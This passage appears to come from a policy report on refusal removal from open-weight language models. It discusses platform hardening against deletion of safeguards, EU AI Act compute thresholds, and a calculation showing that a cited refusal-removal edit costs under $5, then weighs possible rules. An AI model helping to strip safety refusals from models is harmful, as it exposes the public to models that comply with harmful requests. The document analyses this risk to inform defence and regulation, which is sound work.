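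Platforms could also strengthen the models they distribute, for example with DDO. Muhamed and colleagues tried it on seven models beyond the six families in their main tests, tuning each for about ten minutes, and standard deletion then succeeded less than 10% of the time on every one. At that speed, a platform with many thousands of models could tune at least the popular ones.

The originals of most models on a hosting platform are already available elsewhere, so a hardened copy would protect only against people who don't look for the original. Hosting a hardened copy would also make the platform responsible for a file that behaves differently from the one the developer published. Hardening makes more sense when the developer does it before the first release.

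Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models have duties such as documenting them, and a person who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the indicative threshold for this at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Refusal removal falls far below that. A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token of text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

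6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

so the threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴. Arditi and colleagues edited a model of this size for less than $5. If $5 pays for two and a half hours on a processor that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the edit uses at most 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than one part in 200,000 of the threshold, even if the processor works at full speed the whole time. Some of these operations may not count as training at all, since the method only runs the model and multiplies matrices.

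A threshold based on computing makes sense for added capabilities, which usually take a lot of training, but it is a poor measure of whether someone has removed a safeguard. Regulators could instead measure a modification's effect, for example whether the model now complies with many more harmful requests than before. Such a rule would cover refusal removal, but also many people who accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through harmless fine-tuning. Small developers would have to test every model they adapt, and anyone who publishes edited models under a false name could still ignore the rule.

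A narrower rule could apply only to people who deliberately remove safeguards or advertise a model as having none. Many of them openly say that their model has no safeguards, since that is how users find it. The rule would probably lead some to stop advertising this, which would make their models harder for casual users to find and for platforms and researchers to count.

Requiring the original developer to test the model without its safeguards avoids most of these problems. The developer is easy to identify, has the computers and staff to do the work, and can still decide not to release the weights. Anyone who acts after release, including the platform and the regulator, has to deal with copies that nobody can recall.
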